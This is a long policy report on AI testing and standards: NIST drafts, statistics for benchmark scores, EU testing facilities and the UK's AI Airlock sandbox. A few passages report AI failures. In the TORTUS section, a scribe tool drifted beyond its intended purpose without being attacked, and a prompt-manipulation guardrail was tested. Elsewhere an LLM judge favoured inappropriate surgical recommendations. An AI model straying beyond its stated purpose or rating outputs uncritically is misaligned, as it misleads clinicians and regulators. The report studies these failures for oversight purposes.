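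The TEVV draft will go to INCITS/AI, a private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. If SC 42 accepts the project, its members can rewrite the text as they like. According to its *Outline* (2025), NIST expects to have no more influence over the result than any other contributor to a national delegation, and does not plan to maintain the document.

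The openness is an advantage because outsiders cannot read SC 42's working drafts. With a zero draft, a university or small firm can argue about a definition while it is still easy to change.

There is less evidence that the project saves time. NIST took comments on the TEVV outline until September 12, 2025. In slides six months later, NIST (2026) said the next step was to release a full text, but at the end of July 2026 it still listed only an outline. The documentation draft has moved faster, but still took 16 months from the start of the project to reach a full text. If NIST submitted the TEVV draft in early 2027 and SC 42 used its normal limit of 36 months, the standard would arrive in about 2030.

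NIST can also draw on the NIST AI Consortium, which has more than 290 member organisations. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended using it to develop new ways of measuring AI. By March 2026, however, NIST was planning a "re-envisioned" consortium, so it is uncertain what part the current members will play in writing guidance.

### What the TEVV outline would settle

NIST explains that the field is changing too fast to standardise technical details, so its outline proposes a framework for choosing suitable methods. Much of the outline concerns vocabulary, and it contains no runnable tests.

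*Evaluation*, the broadest term, means using a documented method to determine how far a system meets documented criteria. Verification (against the specification) and validation (against users' needs) are two types of evaluation. *Testing* is one method of evaluation and follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure.

Suppose a hospital orders a chatbot that must answer in two languages and refuse questions about doses. The supplier can verify the chatbot by checking both requirements. The chatbot may still fail validation if most patients need advice on doses, because it would meet the specification but be of little use. The supplier cannot discover this without knowing how patients will use the chatbot. If the hospital interviews its nurses about the chatbot, it is evaluating the product but not testing it.

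These distinctions matter in contracts, because a supplier that promises a "validated" chatbot may have checked only the specification. NIST also wants the terms to match their use outside AI. It observes that AI developers use "red teaming" in ways that conflict with its use in other fields and with each other's. A poor definition can distort the test. If a company defines security as a property of the model alone, its testers will ignore the servers and databases around it.

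NIST also lists reasons why AI systems are hard to evaluate. Testers generally cannot prove mathematically how a large model will behave, so they have to rely on probabilities. A result can become outdated when the system's surroundings change. The knowledge needed for a good test is also divided. For example, a model's developer seldom knows how a hospital will use it, while the hospital does not know how the model works.

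NIST's remedy is to have testers explain in more detail what they could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are, and why they made their main choices. This may be the most useful part of the standard, because readers can check whether a report contains these explanations even if no one agrees on the best test.

### NIST AI 800-2: running a benchmark

CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, published NIST AI 800-2 as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026. The draft covers benchmarks that software can run and score automatically, for language models and agents. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it is mainly for technical staff at developers, deployers and third-party testers. It has three parts and a glossary.

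The first part covers defining the objective and choosing benchmarks that match it. For example, a hospital comparing two models for its chatbot might want to know which one answers patients' questions more accurately, and scores on a medical exam may not show this.

The second part covers setting up and running the test. Small technical choices can have large effects here, as the answer-length limit and the parser did in the government institutes' first joint exercise. If the hospital got such a choice wrong for only one of the models, it could easily choose the worse one.

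The third part covers analysing and reporting the results. The hospital's managers need to know whether the better score reflects a better model or just chance in which questions were asked.

CAISI called the practices in its draft "preliminary", acknowledged that testers cannot answer every question about a system with automated benchmarks, and asked readers which practices were well established and which were still emerging. It based the draft partly on its experience testing advanced models with leading American companies.

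The comment period ended on March 31, 2026, but NIST has apparently not published a final version. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the initial draft in its guidance. The centre's news list on NIST's website, which runs to late November, does not mention a final version. A buyer can still ask a tester to follow AI 800-2, but the contract should name the January draft because a later version may differ.

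### Two meanings of accuracy

NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, covers the statistics in more detail. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* for explicitly stating the assumptions behind a score. NIST's *New Report* explains that a single percentage can measure either *benchmark accuracy*, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark, or *generalised accuracy*, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

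Suppose a model takes the same 200-question test many times and always gets the same 194 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is known to be exactly 97 percent, but its generalised accuracy is still uncertain, because it might have done better or worse on another 200 questions about the same subject. The hospital needs generalised accuracy because its patients will ask questions that are not in the benchmark.

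Testers often calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. This works for generalised accuracy but makes the error bars for benchmark accuracy too wide, because it treats a fixed set of questions as a random sample. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy, and a company that advertises a difference in benchmark accuracy may give buyers the impression that the models also differ in generalised accuracy.

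NIST also demonstrates a more elaborate method, the *generalised linear mixed model*, which takes account of how hard each question is. In a simple version, the probability *p* that a model answers a question correctly follows from

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

where *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. If its ability exceeds the difficulty by 2, the chance is about 88 percent. The statistician estimates the abilities and difficulties together from all the answers, treating the difficulties as draws from a larger population.

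NIST tried the method on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. In many cases it gave narrower error bars than the usual methods, but it relies on more assumptions about the data, which a tester has to check.

The method can also reveal problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the models did worst in chemistry. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the ratings may be wrong even for people.

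An average score can also hide how consistent a model is. A group of models averaged about 83 percent on two reasoning tasks, one about tables of penguin data and one about whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered repeated table questions more consistently than repeated logic questions. This difference may matter to users as much as the score, because predictable mistakes are easier to find and work around.

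Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) similarly argues that accuracy is not enough and that reliability should be an objective of testing, citing more than 500 runs with 14 models. NIST could meet much of this request by including AI 800-3's analysis of consistency in the final version of AI 800-2.

### Six failures in 200 trials

Statistical uncertainty matters most when failures are rare. Suppose the hospital sends its chatbot 200 prompts, chosen at random from the kinds of question patients ask, and counts six unsafe answers. The observed failure rate is 3 percent, but the true rate could be higher or lower.

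The Wilson interval, a standard method that dates from 1927, gives a range of plausible values. With an observed rate *p*, *n* trials and *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Putting in 0.03 and 200 gives (0.0396 ± 0.0255) / 1.0192, or about 1.4 to 6.4 percent. If the hospital repeated the exercise many times with new prompts, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. The method also works if the chatbot has no failures in 200 trials. The simplest formula would then give a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval would extend from 0 to 1.9 percent.

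Suppose a competing chatbot gives 12 unsafe answers to a separate sample of 200 prompts. Its failure rate is 6 percent, with an interval of about 3.5 to 10.2 percent. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the two chatbots' rates runs from about −1 to +7 percentage points, which includes zero. If the chatbots were equally safe, a gap at least this large would occur about 15 percent of the time. The first chatbot is probably safer, but the evidence is too weak for its supplier to advertise it as twice as safe.

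With 1,000 prompts per chatbot and unchanged failure rates, the interval for the difference would be about 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, which would support a claim that the first chatbot is safer. A tester who expects true rates of 3 and 6 percent needs roughly 750 prompts per chatbot to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

The tester can also learn more from 200 prompts by giving both chatbots the same ones. If the first chatbot fails on six prompts and the competitor fails on those six and six others, their results differ on six prompts, and the competitor does worse on all of them. If the chatbots were equally safe, a split this uneven would occur only about 3 percent of the time. If they fail on entirely different prompts, the figure is about 24 percent. The totals are six and 12 in both cases, so a buyer should ask for the results for each prompt as well as the overall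 rates.

All these figures assume that the prompts are independent and that the scoring is correct. If the 200 prompts are 20 rewordings each of ten questions, they provide much less information than 200 separate questions would. Incorrect scoring can cause a larger error. An LLM judge that misses half of the unacceptable answers, as one did in the joint exercise on ten languages, would catch only about six of 12 real failures, and confidence intervals would not show this error.

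### Custom tests and human uplift

Benchmarks cannot measure whether patients find a hospital's chatbot easy to use. NIST AI 200-2, released as a draft on August 7, 2026, sets out the TEVV-Athlon framework for designing broader assessments. The system goes through several events, as in a decathlon. An organisation starts from its own objectives and works through four stages to arrive at a set of "Events" and "Tools". These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

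The draft includes a worked example, and the hospital's chatbot can serve as another. The hospital might want to measure accuracy and ease of use. It could plan one event in which software sends scripted questions, and another in which volunteers try to book appointments. Its tools could include an answer key and a questionnaire. The share of correct answers would provide data on accuracy, while the share of successful bookings and the volunteers' ratings would provide data on ease of use.

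The framework is meant to work for everything from simple statistical models to agents. NIST took comments until October 6 and asked for help with the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation. It had proposed definitions of these terms in the outline a year earlier, but apparently had not settled them.

*Uplift* is how much access to AI improves people's success at a task. It matters for national security because a model can score well on a biology exam without helping an amateur make anything dangerous. The amateur might misunderstand its answers, or might have done just as well with a search engine. On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced NIST SP 2400-801, a draft on how to measure uplift. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) Comments are open until February 22, 2027.

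A simple uplift study randomly divides people into two groups, gives one group access to the AI and compares their results. Suppose 20 of 40 people succeed with the AI and 12 of 40 succeed without it. The estimated uplift is 20 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from about −1 to +41. The true effect could therefore be very large or zero. Halving the interval's width would take about 320 people instead of 80. Recruiting them costs far more than sending a chatbot extra prompts, so guidance on designing small studies well would be valuable.

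### General frameworks and prescribed methods

Most of these documents leave the choice of test to the reader, as do Singapore's Starter Kit and the proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8. A tester can comply with such a general framework and still do poor work.

Some commenters wanted NIST to be more specific. In *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, responded to the TEVV outline by asking for three concepts from measurement science. *Construct validity* means that a test measures what it claims to measure. *Internal consistency* means that items intended to measure the same ability give similar results. *Test–retest reliability* means that repeating the test gives a similar score.

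NIST had already planned to define validity and reliability, but only "possibly" their specific types, and Hugging Face asked it to commit to defining those too. They differed more clearly on repeat testing. NIST wrote that a plan may need to include regular re-evaluation, depending on the objectives, while Hugging Face wanted organisations to be required to set rules for when and how often they re-evaluate. Hugging Face also asked NIST to cover contamination and *saturation*, which happens when most models score so highly on a benchmark that it can no longer distinguish between them.

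These requests would make the framework stricter without prescribing a particular set of prompts or a pass mark. A tester could meet a rule on test–retest reliability by running the test twice and publishing both scores, whatever the test was. NIST should adopt such rules because they would expose careless work and would probably still apply after several generations of models. AI 800-3 shows that NIST can be precise where the methods are mature. The formulas for error bars depend on how testers sample questions, not on whose model they are testing.

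Federal agencies could put NIST's testing advice into practice. The Action Plan recommended that NIST publish guidelines for agencies that run their own evaluations. NIST says CAISI also has an agreement to support AI evaluation during procurement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government. If agencies began to ask suppliers for confidence intervals or repeat tests, many companies would have to provide them, even though NIST cannot require it.

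### Three names for one centre

The centre behind much of this guidance was originally called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) describes the centre's task as publishing guidelines and safety mechanisms for developing and using advanced AI responsibly. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the centre released a second draft of advice to developers on preventing deliberate misuse of their models.

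Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By March 2026, NIST listed promoting the adoption of American AI and tracking competition with China among CAISI's focus areas. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a well-known voluntary guide.

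The centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), when the president ordered a change of vocabulary. Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, reported on the president's order at the end of September 2026. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, notes that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. NIST (2026) has also used it in a draft on attacks against machine learning, which belongs to the same new SP 2400 series as the uplift draft. SC 42 still uses "artificial intelligence", so NIST may have to change its terms before submitting a text there.

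NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for risks to national security such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The centre is also meant to assess rival countries' systems, oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and ensure American "dominance" of international standards. This last aim could hurt the zero drafts, because other countries vote on whether SC 42 takes up a project, and some may be suspicious of a text from an agency that openly seeks dominance, even if its definitions are sound.

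Politics has also affected which test results the public sees. In June 2026 the administration told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. The account relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, but in August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

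The Associated Press's November report that the centre had stopped publishing its research was too sweeping. NIST lists assessments of two Chinese models released in June and August 2026, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and the uplift draft came out two weeks after the Associated Press story. The reported limits seem to have affected some kinds of work much more than others.

CAISI drew on its tests of advanced American models when it wrote AI 800-2, so withholding even part of the results weakens the guidance. Full reports would let outsiders see how the centre applied its own advice and where the advice failed. Reports on Chinese models can partly serve this purpose, but testers may have less access to those models than to ones whose developers cooperate.

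The centre also receives only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead the centre to soften its findings, while supporters think it could bring more influence and money.

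In August 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, revised its scientific integrity policy to remove commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data. A senator challenged the decision in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The letter mainly concerns census and economic statistics, but the policy applies to the department's agencies generally. Test results are more exposed to interference than statistical guidance, because any statistician can check the formulas in AI 800-3, but the centre and the developer may be the only ones who know how an unreleased model performed.

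## Testing facilities for regulated sectors in Europe

NIST's testing advice is voluntary, but a company that wants to sell AI for reading X-rays in Europe must show, partly through test results, that the product meets legal requirements. The European Union pays for facilities where developers can have such products tested, although the standards that will specify the requirements are unfinished. Britain's medicines regulator works through tests with a few developers at a time to learn what its rules should require.

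### Four facilities for four sectors

The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs) are groups of sites where developers can try out AI and robots in realistic conditions. TEF-Health covers healthcare, agrifoodTEF covers farming and food, AI-MATTERS covers manufacturing, and CitCom.ai covers cities, according to the European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities*. They accept products at technology readiness levels 6 to 8 out of 9, roughly from a working prototype to a finished product that is not yet in routine use.

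Consortia of research institutes, companies and public bodies run the four facilities. All four started on January 1, 2023, according to FIWARE's *xTEF are Open for Business*. Petra Ritter, a professor at the Charité hospital in Berlin, coordinates TEF-Health, which has 39 partners in eight countries (SwissCore's *Testing facilities serving EU innovation*).

Each facility has a budget of €40 million to €60 million. Half comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund, and the rest from other EU money, national or regional governments, or the partners, according to the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs)*. Across all the facilities, the fund contributes €110 million over five years (European Office of Cyprus' *EU invests €220 million to test AI solutions*), or about €5.5 million a year for each.

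Charité's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities* explains that the support is mainly technical. Developers can get help connecting a product to other equipment, testing it and demonstrating it to customers. LNE, a French testing laboratory that takes part in the scheme, says the services are subsidised and can prepare small firms for the EU's AI law and its standards.

FBK's *Europe launches massive AI test facilities* (2023) compared the TEFs to Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests cars. The comparison is flattering, because Euro NCAP puts competing cars through the same crashes and publishes a star rating for each, whereas a TEF sells services to developers, who decide what they need. In the same announcement, Valentina Ivanova of AI-MATTERS said the tests would show whether products "meet the customer needs", which is a reasonable aim but different from a public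 safety rating.

It is also hard to tell how much the facilities have achieved. The Commission's overview, last updated in September 2026, lists budgets and services but not the number of customers, completed tests or products that later reached the market. After almost four years, taxpayers could reasonably expect all three figures.

### What a test result is worth under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems, which include many medical devices and software for screening job applicants. Article 15 requires such systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure.

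Suppose a start-up books a test of its software for finding fractures on X-rays at a hospital in TEF-Health. (The figures are invented.) The test uses 1,000 old X-rays, 100 of which show a fracture. The two sides agree beforehand that the software should find at least as many fractures as the hospital's junior doctors, who found 92, and raise false alarms on no more than 6 percent of the X-rays without a fracture. The software finds 95 fractures and raises false alarms on 45 of the other 900 X-rays, or 5 percent.

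The software has passed the test, but the start-up still doesn't know whether its accuracy is "appropriate" under Article 15. The *notified body*, the independent organisation that checks the device before it goes on sale, might want more images, a second hospital or separate results for children.

*Harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to reduce this uncertainty. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity* under Article 40, so authorities start by assuming that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. An international document such as ISO/IEC 42119-8 would have this effect only if the European bodies adopted it and the Commission cited it.

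In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards on ten subjects, including accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline. The first draft to reach public comment, in October 2025, was about quality management, which concerns a company's processes. Testing facilities need the standards on accuracy and robustness more, and these are still being prepared.

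The missing standards were one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to delay the law. The resulting amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. (The existing medical device rules continue to apply in the meantime.)

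If the TEFs' five years of EU funding began in January 2023, the funding will end in December 2027, a few weeks after the first of these duties begins and seven months before those for medical devices. Demand for tests will probably be highest just as the subsidy ends. The launch announcement called the facilities "permanent", so the EU and its member states should settle later funding well before then.

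### Sandboxes and testing for the authorities

The Act also requires each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox running, originally by August 2, 2026. Under Article 57, a company agrees a plan with a national authority, develops or tests its system under supervision, and receives a report at the end. Notified bodies and market authorities must take this report "positively into account". If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined under the Act for breaches during the work, though it remains liable for any damage it causes.

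A sandbox therefore offers some legal protection, which a test at a TEF does not. But the authority running it may have no robots, hospital wards or test fields. Under Article 58, sandboxes must direct firms to the TEFs where relevant, and are free for small firms apart from exceptional costs. The start-up with the X-ray software could agree its test plan with the authority, run the test at a TEF hospital, and give the notified body the documents from both.

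Article 84 requires the Commission to designate *Union AI testing support structures* to help enforcement authorities. If an authority suspected that the X-ray software missed more fractures than its maker claimed, it could ask such a structure to test the product independently. TEF partners have relevant skills, but a partner hospital that the start-up had paid for the original test should not also carry out the independent one.

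### The AI Airlock

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) started the AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices, in spring 2024. The government put £1 million towards the launch, according to HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025). Companies paid no fee but had to fund their own studies and obtain their own data, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort*.

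About 40 organisations applied during a two-week window, and roughly three-quarters were firms with 50 employees or fewer. The MHRA chose five, one of which became insolvent. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) gives the results for the other four.

| Product | What it does | Question for the pilot | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartGuideline | Answers doctors' questions from clinical guidelines | Does looking up sources prevent invented answers? | No invented content in 436 answers |
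| AutoImpression | Summarises radiology reports | Can one language model check another's text? | Radiologists agreed with the LLM judge on 65 to 84 percent of ratings |
| OncoFlow | Prepares cancer cases for discussion by specialists | How much explanation do doctors want? | Most wanted detailed reasons |
| FAMOS | Monitors other companies' AI in hospitals | Can trends reveal a risk before it causes harm? | Doctors at one hospital agreed with the AI more often over time |

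The pilot used workshops, computer tests and hospital tests. In the hospital tests, clinicians used the AI with real, anonymised patient data, but its output did not affect anyone's care.

The OncoFlow result is the weakest of the four. The published percentages, such as 44 percent wanting a full account of the data and logic, are consistent with a survey of 16 people. What doctors say they want may also differ from what they read when short of time in a meeting.

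### Counting invented answers

AutoMedica built SmartGuideline on guidance from NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England, and on a standard British reference on medicines. The tool uses retrieval-augmented generation, as did UOB's chatbot in Singapore's pilot. AutoMedica wanted to know whether this method would stop the language model from inventing medical facts.

In February 2025, licensed doctors answered random clinical questions with either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o, without knowing which system they were using. People then checked every output. A hallucination counted as major if it could affect a diagnosis or treatment, and minor otherwise. The team also counted omissions, where a system gave no answer.

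| Version tested | System | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | SmartGuideline | 0 of 413 | 35 of 413 (8.5%) |
| Early prototype | ChatGPT-4o | 6 of 80 (7.5%) | 0 of 80 |
| Later version | SmartGuideline | 0 of 436 | 5 of 436 (1.1%) |
| Later version | ChatGPT-4o | 23 of 436 (5.3%) | 3 of 436 (0.7%) |

The prototype avoided hallucinations partly by leaving about one question in twelve unanswered. AutoMedica then added data on medicines, and the later version's omission rate was close to ChatGPT's. Some failures depended on how a question was worded. The tool could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but it gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

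The difference in hallucinations is far too large to be chance, but SmartGuideline may still invent things occasionally. For 0 failures out of 436, the 95 percent Wilson interval is 0 to about 0.9 percent. At the upper end, a service answering 10,000 questions a day would produce almost 90 hallucinations a day. The MHRA accepts that hallucinations may be too rare to show up before release and recommends monitoring afterwards.

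The comparison also favoured SmartGuideline, because the questions came from the same sources as its database. A general chatbot had to answer from memory or cite a source without access to that database. The result supports using retrieval for questions that the guidelines cover. It is weaker evidence for cases that no single guideline covers, such as a patient with three diseases.

AutoMedica scored the risks by multiplying likelihood by severity. ChatGPT received 3 × 3 = 9, rated high risk, and SmartGuideline received 2 × 1 = 2. The low score depends on the assumption that an omission carries no clinical risk because the doctor receives no information to act on. That assumption is too generous, because a doctor who gets no answer about a referral may not refer the patient.

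The test's biggest weakness is that the company ran it itself. The MHRA never had access to the datasets for the pilot's computer tests and did not review the products' technical files. It defends this by saying the Airlock was meant to reveal regulatory problems, not to approve products. But it also cites the result as a reason to encourage retrieval in future guidance. An independent team should repeat the test with new questions before the MHRA relies much further on the result.

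### A judge that liked recommendations

Philips used a language model to generate 4,000 artificial radiology reports. Developers want artificial reports because real ones contain private information and are hard to obtain. An LLM judge then rated summaries of the reports from 0 to 10 for accuracy, clarity, completeness and groundedness (whether the report supports the summary).

Two radiologists reviewed the judge's ratings of 70 summaries. Between them, they agreed with 84 percent of its ratings for clarity, 78 percent for groundedness, 75 percent for accuracy and 65 percent for completeness. The judge tended to give scores of around 9. It also preferred summaries with recommendations, even inappropriate ones such as surgery, which a radiologist would not normally suggest.

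Some of the disagreement came from the definitions. If a summary left out a finding, the judge often marked it down for groundedness, while the radiologists considered this a problem of completeness. Clearer instructions might fix that, but they would not address the MHRA's concern about circularity, in which one model approves another's mistakes because both have the same blind spots.

Contamination was also a problem because, according to the MHRA, one of the language models in the study had been trained on data that included the hospital dataset used for the test reports. Nobody had time to check whether AutoImpression's own summaries were clinically correct, so the pilot provides more evidence about the method of checking than about the product.

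### Watching doctors agree with the machine

FAMOS, from the company Newton's Tree, tracks the quality of the images an AI system receives, the pattern of its outputs, and how often doctors agree with it. The last measure is meant to detect *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough thought. Newton's Tree tried FAMOS with chest X-ray software at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow, with four readers at each site.

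Agreement with the AI rose over time in Glasgow and stayed fairly stable in Leeds. The Glasgow readers were all trainees and worked irregular hours, including night shifts. Three of the four Leeds readers had more than ten years' experience, and all four read during normal working hours.

The MHRA's summary describes a "pattern of over-reliance" in Glasgow. The detailed case study is more tentative. It calls the analysis interim, says the trend may suggest automation bias, and notes that one reader could be responsible for it. Rising agreement with the software could also mean that the trainees had improved, or had correctly learned to trust it. A hospital could check for over-reliance by adding X-rays that the software is known to misread. If readers accept more of these errors as the weeks pass, they are relying on the software too much.

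The pilot did not establish when an alarm should go off. If the threshold is too low, staff will get too many warnings, and if it is too high, the system will miss the problem it was built to find. The MHRA suggests several levels, so that a small change leads to closer monitoring before anyone has to intervene.

### A guardrail that worked only in the laboratory

The second phase of the AI Airlock ran from April 2025 to March 2026, with seven products chosen from 51 applications. The most useful result in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) comes from TORTUS, a product that listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes.

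British law regulates a device according to its *intended purpose*. Software that only writes down what a doctor says carries less risk than software that suggests a diagnosis, and may face lighter rules. TORTUS tested two filters, one to remove hallucinations and another, the Context Guardrail, to stop users from manipulating the system into doing other tasks.

The hallucination filter worked both in the laboratory and in real use. The Context Guardrail worked well against simulated attacks but had no significant effect in practice, because real users weren't attacking the system. Yet the share of real notes containing material outside the system's intended purpose was about 39 percent without guardrails and 20 percent with them. The system therefore performed other tasks without being attacked, and testing only hostile prompts would not have prepared testers for this.

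This is a strong argument for monitoring after release. But if a fifth of the notes go beyond the purpose stated on the label, it is doubtful that the label still describes the product. The MHRA concludes that disclaimers are not enough and that manufacturers must keep a product within its stated purpose throughout its life.

Human review may not solve the problem either, because people check less carefully once they trust a system. Experts at the Airlock's workshops suggested tracking how long doctors spend on each note and how much they edit. They disagreed about how accurate the system should be. Some wanted fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians admitted they could not guarantee this for their own notes.

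### From findings to rules

The pilot produced 40 recommendations, and the second phase added more. The MHRA wants clearer guidance on hallucinations, intended purpose and performance measures. It also proposes a legal basis for *predetermined change control plans*, which let a manufacturer get approval in advance for specified future updates. For example, if a skin cancer tool performed badly on darker skin, the manufacturer could retrain it without repeating the whole approval process. The manufacturer would still have to show that the update did not make the tool worse for other patients.

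None of this is binding yet. The MHRA states that neither the pilot report nor the second report is formal guidance. In 2025 Britain introduced stricter rules for monitoring medical devices after their release, but it had drafted them before the pilot's results were available.

The Airlock has had more influence through the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent group that advises the MHRA and drew on the Airlock's findings. In September 2026 the commission recommended a staged rollout and continuous monitoring of new tools, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6. The emphasis on monitoring fits the Airlock's findings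 well, but the commission also held a public consultation and may have reached the same view without the Airlock.

### Selling tests and learning from them

| | EU testing facilities | AI Act sandboxes | AI Airlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | The developer | The developer and a national authority | The regulator and the developer |
| Who pays | The developer, with a public subsidy | The public, for most costs to small firms | The public runs the programme; the developer funds its study |
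| What the developer gets | Test results and technical help | A report that authorities must consider, and some protection from fines | Advice and a published case study |
| Route to a norm | Through standards that others write | Through what authorities learn | Through recommendations to the regulator |

The European approach can serve many more companies, and they do not have to persuade a regulator that their problem is interesting. However, a developer may pay for a test this year and then find that the final standard requires a different one. Some of the work will still be useful. For example, a system's results on a well-labelled set of X-rays can be scored again with a new formula. A facility could make this easier by giving customers the result for every test case as well as the overall score.

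The British approach gives evidence to the people who write the guidance before they write it. The MHRA learned something from TORTUS about real use that a standards committee might not have guessed. But 11 products in two years is a small sample, and their makers volunteered. The programme also has to stay independent of companies whose products the MHRA may later have to police. One interviewee in the evaluation described the Airlock team and its expert committee as a "firewall" between the two sides.

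The independent evaluations of the Airlock found that participants liked it but had too little time. The University of Nottingham, which evaluated the pilot, heard that designing tests took longer than some companies expected and that the schedule limited the depth of the tests. AutoMedica postponed one planned analysis because of the cost. Companies still considered the burden proportionate, partly because they would have had to do much of the testing anyway.

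Woodnewton, the research agency that evaluated the second phase, reported complaints about paperwork, unclear terms and workshops that could be too theoretical. Technical experts wanted six to 12 months for testing. The most consistent demand was for actual guidance, and participants stressed that the programme's long-term credibility would depend on a visible effect on regulation.

The MHRA has responded with a third phase, funded for three years. It plans to study problems in greater depth and tie the outputs to specific MHRA actions and policy priorities. Applications opened on the day of the government's response, and the phase will focus on monitoring and managing devices after release, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The longer funding should make more thorough studies possible, but it will not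 fix the uneven methods, which arose because each company in the first two phases tested its own product in its own way. The MHRA could require common elements such as a minimum sample, independent scoring and access to the test data, and leave the rest to the developer.

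## The limits of codifying a practice that keeps changing

One objection to writing rules for AI testing is that the tests may be out of date before the rules come into use. Recent evidence supports this objection for particular tests and set-ups, but much less for the principles behind them.

### Six months against three years

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people, who can solve all the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, leading models scored under 1 percent. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) described it as the only general benchmark for agents that was not yet saturated.

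On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with an adapted one. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 and 100 percent, respectively.

Earlier benchmarks in the series lasted longer. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most AI systems scored below 20 percent on the first for five years, until 2024. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in an annual competition on the second rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026.

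ISO and IEC allow 36 months for a standard to reach the approval stage. Countries finished voting on whether to start work on ISO/IEC 42119-8 in June 2025, and a month later ARC Prize previewed ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games. While the standard was still a working draft, the benchmark launched and a system with an adapted set-up scored within a tenth of a point of perfect on it. A committee that had written those games into a standard would have published a test that could no longer separate the best models, at least with that set-up.

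The difference between Astra's two scores comes from the *harness*, the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories (*compaction*). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the two settings on, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

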